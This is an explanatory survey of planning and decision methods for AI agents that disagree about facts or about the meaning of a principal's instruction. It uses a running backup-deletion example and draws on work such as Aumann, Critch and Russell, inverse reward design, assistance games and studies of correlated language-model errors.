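Conformant planning looks for a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every starting state the planner considers possible, without any observations along the way. Moving backup 1 and deleting backup 2 is such a plan, because it frees 350 GB and keeps a copy of everything whether or not the tape is readable. When agents disagree only about the starting facts, this requirement is the same as Belesiotis, Rovatsos and Rahwan's strict definition, under which a plan must solve each agent's own planning problem.

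A conformant planner keeps track of a set of possible states. It can use an action only if its preconditions hold in every state in the set, and it then works out the result for each state. With n unsettled yes-or-no facts, there can be 2ⁿ states and 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of states. Three facts give 8 states and 256 sets. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and the number of sets has 309 digits. Planners use compact descriptions to avoid listing them all, but the search can still be far harder than classical planning.

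The plan may also be expensive. Moving the backup costs 5, while A expects to lose 1.05 by testing and B expects to lose 4. Conformant planning ignores how likely each state is, so it would rule out deleting backup 1 even if both agents were 99.9999% sure of the tape. A third agent that distrusted rented storage could leave the team with no plan. Even Belesiotis's planners, which only have to follow the stronger evidence, solved far fewer problems as contradictions became more common. Conformant planning is best kept for mistakes that nobody could undo and facts that nobody can check in time.

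### Planning with what other agents believe

In epistemic planning, the agents' beliefs are part of the state, so a planner can work out how an action or message would change what another agent believes. It can also plan around beliefs that are false according to its own model.

*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) describes a planner for a robot that works with a person it can't control. The robot and the person have to put cubes from two tables into boxes, with each table's cubes in a separate box. While the person is away at the other table, the robot may put a cube into one of the boxes. The person will see the cube on returning if the box is transparent, but won't know which box to use if it is opaque. With an opaque box, the robot can explain, wait for a question, or save one cube and place it while the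 person is watching.

The planner corrects a false belief only if it matters to the task. It also expects the person to take a step only if they could carry it out in every situation they still consider possible. This second rule applies the conformant requirement to another agent's beliefs. A could use the same idea by running the restore test where B can see the result. If A tested the tape without B seeing the result and then deleted backup 1, B might think the only copy was gone and stop the migration.

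Agents can also agree on something useful while holding different beliefs about the details. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, give the example of a number in a box. One agent looks and sees a 2. After it turns away, a hidden agent subtracts 1, and a second agent then looks and sees a 1. In this model, an agent goes on believing what it last saw until it has evidence of a change. Each agent saw the other look, so each wrongly assumes that the other believes the same number. Yet both believe the number is below 3, both believe the other believes this, and so on without end. Hu and colleagues call this a common belief, and their planner can take such a belief as a goal. Unlike common knowledge, a common belief can be false. If the hidden agent raised the number to 5 after both agents had looked away, they would still share the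 belief that it was below 3.

Some teams have to coordinate without messages. *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (Amornbunchornvej, 2026) describes implicit coordination as one agent planning on the assumption that another will recognise the plan and continue it. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025) considers three robots that must divide themselves between two tasks, one of which needs two robots. A robot that only watches the others can misjudge where they are going. In the paper's method, each robot therefore considers what the others would infer from its movements, so that it can move in a way that makes its choice clear. This worked better than a greedy method and than reasoning only from the robot's own observations.

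Epistemic planning takes a lot of computation because the planner has to store beliefs about beliefs. It usually represents them as a Kripke structure, a graph in which each point is a possible world and arrows show which worlds each agent considers possible. Several points can share the same facts but differ in what the agents believe about one another. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) report in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* that these graphs can grow without limit as plans get longer, and that only a few planners handle the problem without restrictions. They trained a neural network to estimate how far each state is from the goal, which let their planner handle larger problems.

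### Can honest agents go on disagreeing?

A and B have compared their evidence and still give very different probabilities. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people start with the same probabilities (their priors), and their probabilities for an event after seeing some evidence (their posteriors) are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Two people have common knowledge of something if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

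The proof is short. Let E be the event and P the smallest set of possible states, including the true one, that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's possible information divides P into separate pieces P₁, P₂ and so on. The first person's posterior, q₁, is common knowledge, so it must be the same in every piece:

p(E ∩ Pⱼ) = q₁p(Pⱼ) for every j.

Adding these equations gives p(E ∩ P) = q₁p(P). The same reasoning for the second person gives p(E ∩ P) = q₂p(P), so q₁ = q₂.

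Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In Aumann's example, written here with numbers, somebody picks 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and two people each judge how likely it is that the number is 1 or 4. The first person learns only whether the number is at most 2, and the second learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, the first person's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But the second person can't rule out 3, and if the number were 3, the first person would not know whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1. Suppose they now announce their posteriors in turn. The second person says "1/3", which rules out 4. The first person then repeats "1/2", which rules out 3, because if the number were 3 the first person would now say "0". Both posteriors are then 1/2.

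A probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with no idea how biased a coin is. Each tosses it once. One gets heads and the other gets tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed once, they will both settle on 1/2 after exchanging these probabilities. But somebody who got three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3, so a listener who didn't know the number of tosses couldn't tell how far to move. Aumann concludes that the two would then have to keep exchanging revised probabilities until they agreed. They could save time by reporting their tosses, as A and B do by exchanging the log and the error report.

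If A and B remain at 0.99 and 0.4, at least one of Aumann's conditions must fail. They may have different priors or may not have finished revising their probabilities. One may suspect the other of reasoning badly or reporting dishonestly. The theorem also assumes that both agents update by the rules of probability and that this is common knowledge.

Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. Aumann points out that people who respect each other may often disagree because they suspect each other of bias, so their disagreement need not count against this view. With programs, it can be hard to separate information from priors. A may have learned from a site where tapes rarely fail and B from one where they often do. Harsanyi would call that a difference in information, but the agents can't exchange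 it if neither has kept the records it learned from.

### Weighing the beliefs

The simplest way to combine the two probabilities is to average them, which gives 0.695. The expected losses are then 61 for deleting, 5 for moving and about 2.5 for testing, so testing again has the lowest expected loss.

Averaging can give a badly wrong answer when agents have private evidence. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives the example of an urn in which a few of the balls, say 10%, are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Each then tells an observer, but not the other person, how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If both say 10%, the average is 10%, but the right answer is 100%. Each person would say 10% only after drawing a white ball, so two white balls must have been drawn. Agents should therefore share their evidence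 first and average their probabilities only if they still disagree.

The weights also need a justification. Hu and colleagues note that systems for merging conflicting beliefs usually give some agents or statements priority over others. Their own system removes both sides of a conflict, which would leave A and B as a group with no belief about the tape. Giving one agent full priority makes it the authority. That makes sense if the agent has a better record with this kind of tape, but less sense if it only sounds more certain. Dana can decide how much risk to take with the tape, though her decision won't affect whether it is readable.

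Another approach is to let the weights depend on how well each agent's predictions turn out. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, arrived at this rule by studying two parties who share a machine but have different beliefs and different goals. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Harsanyi had shown that when the parties share the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, the numbers that measure how much they value each outcome. Critch proved that with different beliefs the weights have to change. After observations o, the machine should choose the action that maximises

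w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁(o) is the probability party 1 gave to those observations, given the machine's actions so far, and E₁[U₁] is the utility party 1 would now expect. The party that predicted the observations better therefore gains influence.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If their robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

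Suppose the starting weights are equal and the cake is red. Alice's weight is now nine times Bob's, so giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. Fixed weights can't produce this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, Bob always gets the whole cake. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits it, and above 2/3, Alice always gets it all. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot may choose between two of these divisions, but one party still expects no more than 20.

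Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in a small grid world. One party believed that the robot's moves always worked, the other believed that they failed 20% of the time, and each wanted the robot to reach a different square. In a world where every move worked, the robot first headed for the second party's square. It turned towards the first party's square after eight successful moves, a run to which the second party would have given a probability of only about 17%. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first party's weight immediately dropped to zero. Desai and colleagues also calculated what the losing party would expect at each step, and found that its expectations could fall sharply partway through, which might tempt it to withdraw.

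A and B have the same goal, so for them the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian weighting of their two models. Suppose they start with equal weights. A gave a failed restore test a probability of 0.01 and B gave it 0.6, so if the test fails, A's weight falls to 1/61, or about 1.6%. If it succeeds, A's weight rises to about 71%. The new weights could help them settle the next dispute, but the drop after a failure is a harsh penalty for one bad forecast. The calculation assumes that one agent's whole model is right and the other's is wrong, so A would lose nearly all its influence over everything its model covers, including matters unrelated to tapes.

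Critch lists other limitations. The rule assumes that the parties have already taken each other's views into account, and it doesn't include a way for them to trade information. It also doesn't show which starting weights are fair or prevent a party from misreporting its beliefs. Another problem arises if A and B have different goals because they read "old" differently. The rule would then give the better forecaster of tape failures more influence over which backups count as old, although skill at forecasting tape failures is no evidence of understanding what Dana meant.

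### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Alice accepts the bet on the cake because she expects it to be red, and Bob accepts it because he expects it to be green. Mongin calls it spurious unanimity when parties prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. His example is a poor country considering a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some people want the bridge because they expect it to end the country's old way of life, while others want it because they expect so little traffic that the old way of life will survive. Mongin argues that their unanimous vote gives an outside organisation no reason either to pay for the bridge or to refuse.

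Mongin considers a restricted principle, under which a shared preference counts only if people also agree on which events are more likely and which outcomes are better. He thinks even this restriction isn't enough, because people who agree on the probabilities can all be wrong in a way an observer could detect, as in the urn example.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose a weaker condition in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Everyone should prefer the new option under their own beliefs, and there should be some single belief under which everyone would prefer it. No one needs to hold that belief. The condition is meant to exclude bets while allowing people to share risks.

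In their example of a bet, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a 1/3 chance. Each stakes a dollar. Both expect to gain, but no single probability would let both expect to gain. In their example of risk sharing, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry puts it at 0.3 but is willing to supply the $1 million for half the profit. At any shared probability above 1/6, Barry would expect to gain, and Agnes would be better off because she could profit without risking anything. The deal therefore passes, although they disagree about the odds.

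The bet on the cake fails this condition. Alice prefers it to an even split only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. Yet Critch and Russell's result means that a Pareto-optimal policy will include bets of this kind. They see this as an advantage, because parties who expect more from a shared machine are less likely to build rival ones. Each party is also the only judge of its own interests, and refusing the bet would leave both expecting less. Gilboa and colleagues, however, argue that differences in taste are a good reason to trade because tastes can't be wrong, whereas in a bet at least one side must be mistaken. The bet also doesn't produce any more cake.

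The two conditions give different results for the restore test. A thinks the copy is more likely good than bad, and B thinks the opposite, so their agreement to run the test doesn't count under Mongin's restricted principle. The agreement passes the no-betting condition, because any shared probability between 0.2 and about 0.995 would lead both agents to choose the test. The no-betting condition is weaker, but it seems right here, because the test is worthwhile when the agents don't know what it will show, and its value doesn't depend on either of them being wrong.

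However, when agents have the same goal and weigh the downsides the same way, the no-betting condition doesn't rule out any plan they both prefer. If A and B both prefer a plan, B would still prefer it with A's beliefs, so A's beliefs can serve as the single shared belief. Suppose there may be a second copy of backup 1 at another site, and the agents have no time to check either copy.

| | Tape copy is good | Other site has a copy | Neither, if the two are independent | Expected loss from deleting |
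|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.98 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1.98 |

Both agents would rather delete the backup than accept a loss of 5 to move it, and the no-betting condition allows this. But each relies on a copy that the other thinks almost certainly doesn't exist. If each is right that the other's copy doesn't exist, deleting the backup destroys the last copy. Averaging the agents' probabilities for each copy separately gives 0.5 per copy, a 25% chance that neither exists, and an expected loss of 50. Averaging their expected losses still gives 1.98. The results differ because the first method allows for both agents being wrong, while the second assumes that one of them is right about everything.

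Counting the plan as agreed is reasonable if the agents are risking only their own interests. But A and B are risking Dana's interests, which puts her in the position of Mongin's outside observer. She would want to know that they trust different copies before she relied on their agreement, so they should record their reasons with the plan. The no-betting condition also depends on agents having definite probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the condition may be too narrow for agents without them.

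### How much communication agreement takes

Agents that want to agree on the facts themselves also have to exchange enough information. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives a lower bound for N agents and M tasks, where each task is to agree on the expected value of some quantity. The agents' expectations must come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi argues that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

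M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

In the hard case that Nayebi constructs for two agents, t bits are too few if 2ε × 2ᵗ is less than 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this rules out five bits, since 0.64 is less than 0.95, but not six. Communication therefore isn't what stops A and B from agreeing on a single fact. Even for ten agents and a thousand facts, the formula gives only about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, if its constant factor is 1. This is a lower bound, though, so an actual discussion may need much more.

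The number of agents may also matter less than the factor N² implies. Nayebi gets this factor by counting every pair of agents, but one message can sometimes help many pairs. If each agent holds one relevant number, one agent can act as coordinator, collect the others' numbers, calculate the answer and send it back. This takes 2(N − 1) messages, which grows linearly with N. The factor M is more serious, because it would exceed a billion if the agents tried to agree separately on every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts.

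Agents can avoid much of this communication by agreeing only on what affects their choice. If A and B already agree on the costs, each needs to send just one bit to confirm that its probability for a good copy lies between 0.2 and 0.995.

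## Planning with several possible readings of an instruction

Suppose A and B have run the restore test, and the tape copy of backup 1 is good. They now agree on every fact about the disk, the tape and the migration. A still wants to delete backups 1 and 2, but B still objects to deleting backup 2, because they disagree about what Dana meant by "old".

### Why a dispute about intent is different

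The methods for factual disputes assume a shared goal, but A and B have different goals. On A's reading, deleting backups 1 and 2 is what Dana asked for, but on B's reading it removes a backup she wanted to keep. More evidence about the disk can't show which reading is right, because Belesiotis's test takes the goal as given.

The evidence is also harder to get, because what Dana meant lies partly in her mind. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) separate uncertainty about what a task means from uncertainty about evidence, permitted methods and authority. They predict that when the meaning is unclear, clarifying it will help more than giving a model extra time to search for a plan. Their paper is conceptual and does not test this, but the prediction fits the backups example, since A and B would not learn what "old" means by searching longer for a plan.

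A mistake about intent can also stay hidden for longer than a mistake about a fact. If the agents had wrongly trusted a bad tape, an attempt to restore it would have failed and exposed the mistake. But if both agents read "old" as more than 30 days when Dana meant more than one year, nothing fails. The agents delete both backups, the disk has 350 GB free, a validator passes the plan and the migration goes ahead, so nobody notices the mistake until Dana looks for backup 2.

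### A reading as a hypothesis about the principal

Agents can still use many of their existing methods if they treat each reading as a hypothesis about the principal. A's reading becomes the claim that Dana wants the backups over 30 days old deleted, which may be true or false. The agents can give the claim a probability and revise it by Bayes' rule when they see new evidence e:

P(reading | e) ∝ P(e | reading) × P(reading).

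Suppose A gives the 30-day reading a probability of 0.98 and B gives it 0.3. If they find a message from Dana that is three times as likely under the one-year reading as under the 30-day reading, A's probability falls to about 0.94 and B's to 0.125. The agents can argue separately about what counts as a good reason for preferring one reading.

This approach assumes that Dana has a definite intention. She may never have thought about backups between 30 days and a year old, in which case neither hypothesis describes anything she had in mind. A's 0.98 is then at best a forecast of what she would say if somebody asked. Her answer might depend on how they asked, or on what the agents had already done. She might be glad to keep backup 2 if B had moved it to rented storage, but decide that it was old enough to go if A had deleted it. An agent could then mistake her answer for proof that it had understood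 her. When the principal has not decided, the agents need her to make a decision, which better inference cannot replace.

### Choosing between three plans

Three plans would free the 300 GB. Plan 1 deletes backups 1 and 2, plan 2 deletes backup 1 and moves backup 2 to rented storage, and plan 3 moves both. Each move carries a penalty of 5. Deleting a backup Dana wanted carries a penalty of 100, less than the 200 for destroying an only copy, because both backups now have complete copies elsewhere.

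| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if "old" means over 30 days | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Loss if "old" means past one year | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| A's expected loss | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| B's expected loss | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Maximum regret | 95 | 5 | 10 |

A prefers plan 1 and B prefers plan 2. Plan 1 has the lowest expected loss only if the 30-day reading has a probability above 0.95, and A's probability is above that figure while B's is below it. Dana's message would have been enough to change A's choice.

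The regret of a plan under a reading is how much worse it does than the best plan for that reading. Under the one-year reading, plan 1 has a loss of 100 and plan 2 has a loss of 5, so plan 1 has a regret of 95. Under the 30-day reading, plan 1 is best and plan 2 has a regret of 5. A cautious team picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is plan 2. This rule doesn't use probabilities, so A and B can follow it without settling their dispute. From A's point of view, choosing plan 2 adds 3 to the expected loss.

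### The stated goal as evidence

So far, A and B have simply asserted their probabilities. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives one way to derive them. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She never imagines that the robot will meet lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally drives straight in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is more likely to state a reward the better the resulting behaviour would score on the true reward in the environment the designer had in mind.

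The robot reasons in four steps:

1. It works out how it would have behaved in Alice's training environment under her stated reward w̃. The vector φ̃ summarises that behaviour, for example how much time the robot spends on grass.
2. For each candidate true reward w, it calculates how good that behaviour would have been, wᵀφ̃.
3. It turns this score into the probability that Alice would have stated w̃ if she wanted w.
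4. It multiplies by the prior probability of w.

The result is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w),

where β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards that she could have stated. The training environment has no lava, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns what Alice thinks of grass but stays uncertain about lava. It then chooses the route that does best under the worst reward in a sample of plausible ones. In simulations, robots that planned this way drove into lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally.

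The same is true of Dana's instruction. Suppose she gave it last year, when the disk held one backup from 14 months earlier and one from the week before, and was happy with the result. The agents would have deleted the same backup under either reading, so her approval is no evidence of whether she would want a three-month-old backup deleted.

The formula requires the agents to know more than they probably do. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes as known, among other things, the set of rewards the designer could have stated and how the agent would have behaved under each. In Dana's case, the agents would need to know which other words she might have used and what she expected the agents to do with them. The paper also assumes that the designer "knows implicitly" what the true reward is, so the method does not cover an undecided principal.

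Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case because a robot that maximises expected reward acts as if the average reward were certain. They point out that the worst case is meaningful only relative to some reference point. Suppose that, under the 30-day reading, Dana had wanted the job done last week, so every plan carries an unavoidable loss of 200. The worst-case losses of the three plans become 200, 205 and 210, and the worst-case rule switches to plan 1, although the differences between the plans are the same as before. Maximum regret still favours plan 2, because it compares each plan with the best one available under the same reading.

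### Learning from what the principal does

A principal's actions are also evidence of what an instruction means. An assistance game is a model in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Here s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and θ describes the goal, which only the person knows at first. Because the assistant's reward depends on the true θ, it has a reason to find out which reading is right. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

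For years, researchers could solve only tiny games, usually with about ten possible goals, because the assistant has to plan over everything it might come to believe about θ. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to a house-building game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They trained a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next action, and the assistant used these predictions to search for good moves. When a person broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often worked out the mistake and removed the other misplaced blocks. People rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

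The method depends on a good model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models of near-optimal builders predicted real people's actions poorly, so they trained the assistant with a model that combined imitation and planning.

An assistant that starts out too sure of one goal can misread even helpful actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this for a robot that assumes the person acts as if working alone. Suppose an action is one of k equally good actions under the true goal and one of m under a rival goal, with k no larger than m. If the robot's prior for the true goal is b, then even with a perfectly rational person its new probability is

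mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, with k = 1 and m = 2. If the robot assigns the wrong shape a probability above 2/3, the person cannot stop it from building that shape.

The same can happen to A. Suppose Dana logs in and deletes backup 1 herself. Under the one-year reading, that is the only backup she would delete. Under the 30-day reading, she would delete both and be equally likely to start with either. A's probability for the one-year reading therefore rises from 0.02 to only about 0.039 (0.04/1.02). Deleting backup 2 then has an expected loss of 3.9, which is less than the 5 for moving it, so A deletes it.

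Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is to have the robot assume that the person chooses actions partly in order to be understood. If Dana had wanted both backups gone and knew that A was watching, she could have started with backup 2, which would have left no doubt. Her starting with backup 1 suggests that she wants to keep backup 2. They prove that in a certain class of games, the robot can identify the goal this way in a single step. Dana may not have been thinking about A at all, but they argue that the robot is still easier to correct because it responds more strongly to what people do. For A, overreacting would mean one unnecessary move, so the assumption seems worth making.

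A person and an assistant who work together repeatedly can also learn how to signal to each other. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to do this. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward is at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The person's preferences may change from round to round, as long as the changes don't depend on what has happened in the game. If the changes do depend on it, learning provably faces fundamental limits, which is a problem if Dana makes up her mind in response to what the agents do.

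### Planning for several formulas at once

Linear temporal logic can express instructions about the order of events or about things that must never happen. It uses F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". For example, G ¬d₃ means that the agents never delete backup 3.

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) starts from a probability distribution over such formulas and gives four criteria for choosing a plan.

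| Criterion | What the plan should do |
|---|---|
| Most likely | Satisfy the most probable formula and ignore the rest |
| Maximum coverage | Satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities |
| Minimum regret | Maximise the total probability of the satisfied formulas minus that of the violated ones |
| Chance constrained | Drop the least likely formulas, up to a total probability of δ, and apply the minimum-regret score to the others |

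Their "minimum regret" is a probability-weighted score, so it differs from the maximum-regret rule that selected plan 2. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a follow-up, gives a table-setting example with two formulas. Both require the robot to place the bowl and never place the fork. One, which has probability 0.3, also requires it to place the plate before the bowl. Placing only the bowl violates that formula but satisfies the other, so it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both and scores 1.

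The criteria can disagree when the formulas conflict. Shah and colleagues give an example of three formulas with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, where a plan can satisfy either the first two or the third. Maximum coverage selects a plan that satisfies the first two, although both are probably wrong, while minimum regret selects one that satisfies the third.

To find a plan, the method turns each formula into a small state machine that records what remains to be done. It runs the machines side by side and gives a reward once each formula is either satisfied or violated. The number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of formulas, though many combinations never occur.

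Shah and colleagues tested the method on setting a dinner table with eight objects, three of which had to be placed in a fixed order. The robot had learned a distribution over 25 formulas from 30 demonstrations, and the true formula was the fourth most likely. They ran 20,000 simulations for each version.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Runs that broke a rule | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|
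| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

A planner that used only the most likely formula broke a rule about half the time, because that formula left out part of the required order. Adding two more formulas nearly eliminated these violations.

For the backups, the two readings could be:

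- **Over 30 days:** F d₁ ∧ F d₂ ∧ G ¬d₃
- **Past one year:** F d₁ ∧ G ¬d₂ ∧ G ¬d₃

No plan satisfies both formulas, because one requires the agents to delete backup 2 and the other forbids it. Minimum regret gives plan 1 a score of 0.96 for A and −0.4 for B, so the agents still disagree. An unnecessary move also lowers the score as much as a wrong deletion, since a plan either satisfies a formula or doesn't. If Dana's "delete" were a permission rather than an order, the first formula would leave out F d₂. Plan 2 would then satisfy both formulas, and A would choose it too.

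Shah and colleagues learned their formulas from demonstrations, but newer work obtains them from sentences. In *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026) use the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". This could mean that the robot must avoid A in either case, or only on the way to C. Their system keeps several grammatical analyses of the sentence, translates each into a formula, merges duplicates and gives each remaining formula a score, which it can convert into a probability. It can then show the user a route for each formula.

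These scores measure how well the grammar supports a reading, which may differ from how likely this user is to mean it. The system also handles only ambiguity in sentence structure. Dana's sentence has the same structure in both readings, so the agents would need another way to find the two meanings of "old".

### How well people and models infer an intention

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested how well people and language models infer what a principal wants. A simulated principal moves around a grid of locked doors, keys and gems, and asks the agent for help. The agent must work out which gem the principal wants and plan accordingly. In one of the 20 scenarios, the principal walks towards a blue key and asks, "Can you go get the red key?" There are two red keys, one of them behind a blue door, and the principal needs the accessible one. Only 56% of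 people understood what the principal was trying to do.

In the study, 52 people each completed ten scenarios. The models received either two walkthroughs, as the participants did, or seven worked examples with some extra rules.

| | Correct intention | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.4% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o, seven examples | 85% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, two walkthroughs | 50% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1, seven examples | 80% | 70% |
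| DeepSeek-R1, two walkthroughs | 60% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-27B, seven examples | 30% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-27B, two walkthroughs | 5% | 5% |

The gap between GPT-4o's 85% and the human average is not statistically significant, and all three models are old by late-2026 standards. The human result is less dated. People misread about one request in five even though each scenario had a definite right answer, so agents should expect some misreadings however good their models are.

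The models were also poor at recognising clear instructions. With seven examples, GPT-4o identified all 12 unclear instructions, but its reported precision implies that it also labelled five of the eight clear ones as unclear. With two walkthroughs, it labelled every instruction as unclear.

### When the right reading is not on the list

All these methods choose among readings that somebody has already listed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work well unless the candidates include something close to the true reward. For example, Dana might have meant the backups of a system the company has retired, none of which are on this disk. Plan 1 would then lose 200, plan 2 would lose 105, and plan 3 would lose only 10.

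If the agents add every conceivable reading to the list, a very unlikely one can determine which plan they choose. With this third reading included, the maximum regrets become 190, 95 and 10, so the cautious choice switches to plan 3 however unlikely the new reading is. If its probability is ε, plan 2 has an expected loss of 5 + 100ε, so plan 3 is better only when ε is above 0.05. The agents therefore need a probability threshold below which they ignore a reading, so they again need the probabilities that the regret rule was meant to avoid.

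An incomplete list of readings may still be good enough if it covers the ways a plan could go wrong. In the dinner-table test, the version that used three formulas left out the true one, which was fourth, yet it broke a rule in only 13 of 20,000 runs. Together, the three formulas presumably contained the missing rules.

Agents can also watch for evidence that doesn't fit any reading they are considering. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot that sees an action that is unlikely under all its hypotheses would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. If Dana marked backup 1 "do not delete", that would be surprising under both readings, and A and B should stop and look for another reading.

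### When agents share a misreading

If A and B had both read "old" as more than 30 days, they would have agreed without discussion. Their agreement would be weaker evidence that this reading is right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each picks the right one of two readings 80% of the time.

| How their mistakes are related | Both right | Both wrong | Chance they are right when they agree |
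|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| If one is wrong, the other is wrong half the time | 70% | 10% | 87.5% |
| Always the same | 80% | 20% | 80% |

If three independent agents all agreed, they would be right 98.5% of the time, which is enough to justify plan 1. They would still be right only 80% of the time if they were copies of one agent.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that language models often make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A larger set of 349 models showed the same pattern. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.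 Choosing a second model from another developer should therefore help, but less than if their mistakes were independent. The study did not test how models interpret instructions, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

Running one model several times is weaker still, because most runs may converge on the same wrong answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sets out to measure this pattern. A vote doesn't help if most agents share the mistake. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes judging the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. That can select a correct answer that only a minority gave, but at least one agent must have thought of the right reading.

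Discussion can also create a shared misreading. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between errors that agents share from the start and errors they adopt to match the apparent consensus. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) tested nine models for the second kind. Ambiguous public comments could move agents away from correct private judgements, and showing them everyone's recorded judgements often corrected this. A and B should therefore each write down a reading of Dana's instruction before they talk. This won't reveal a mistake they both started with, so it also helps to give them different evidence, such as Dana's past requests for one and the company's retention policy for the other.

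### When caution makes agents useless

An agent that guards against every reading may get little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, even a giant pot of gold. Caution can also cost more in the backups example. If A's probability is right, using plan 2 in 100 similar cases would cost 500 in total, compared with an expected 200 for plan 1. If B's is right, the expected cost of plan 1 would be 7,000.

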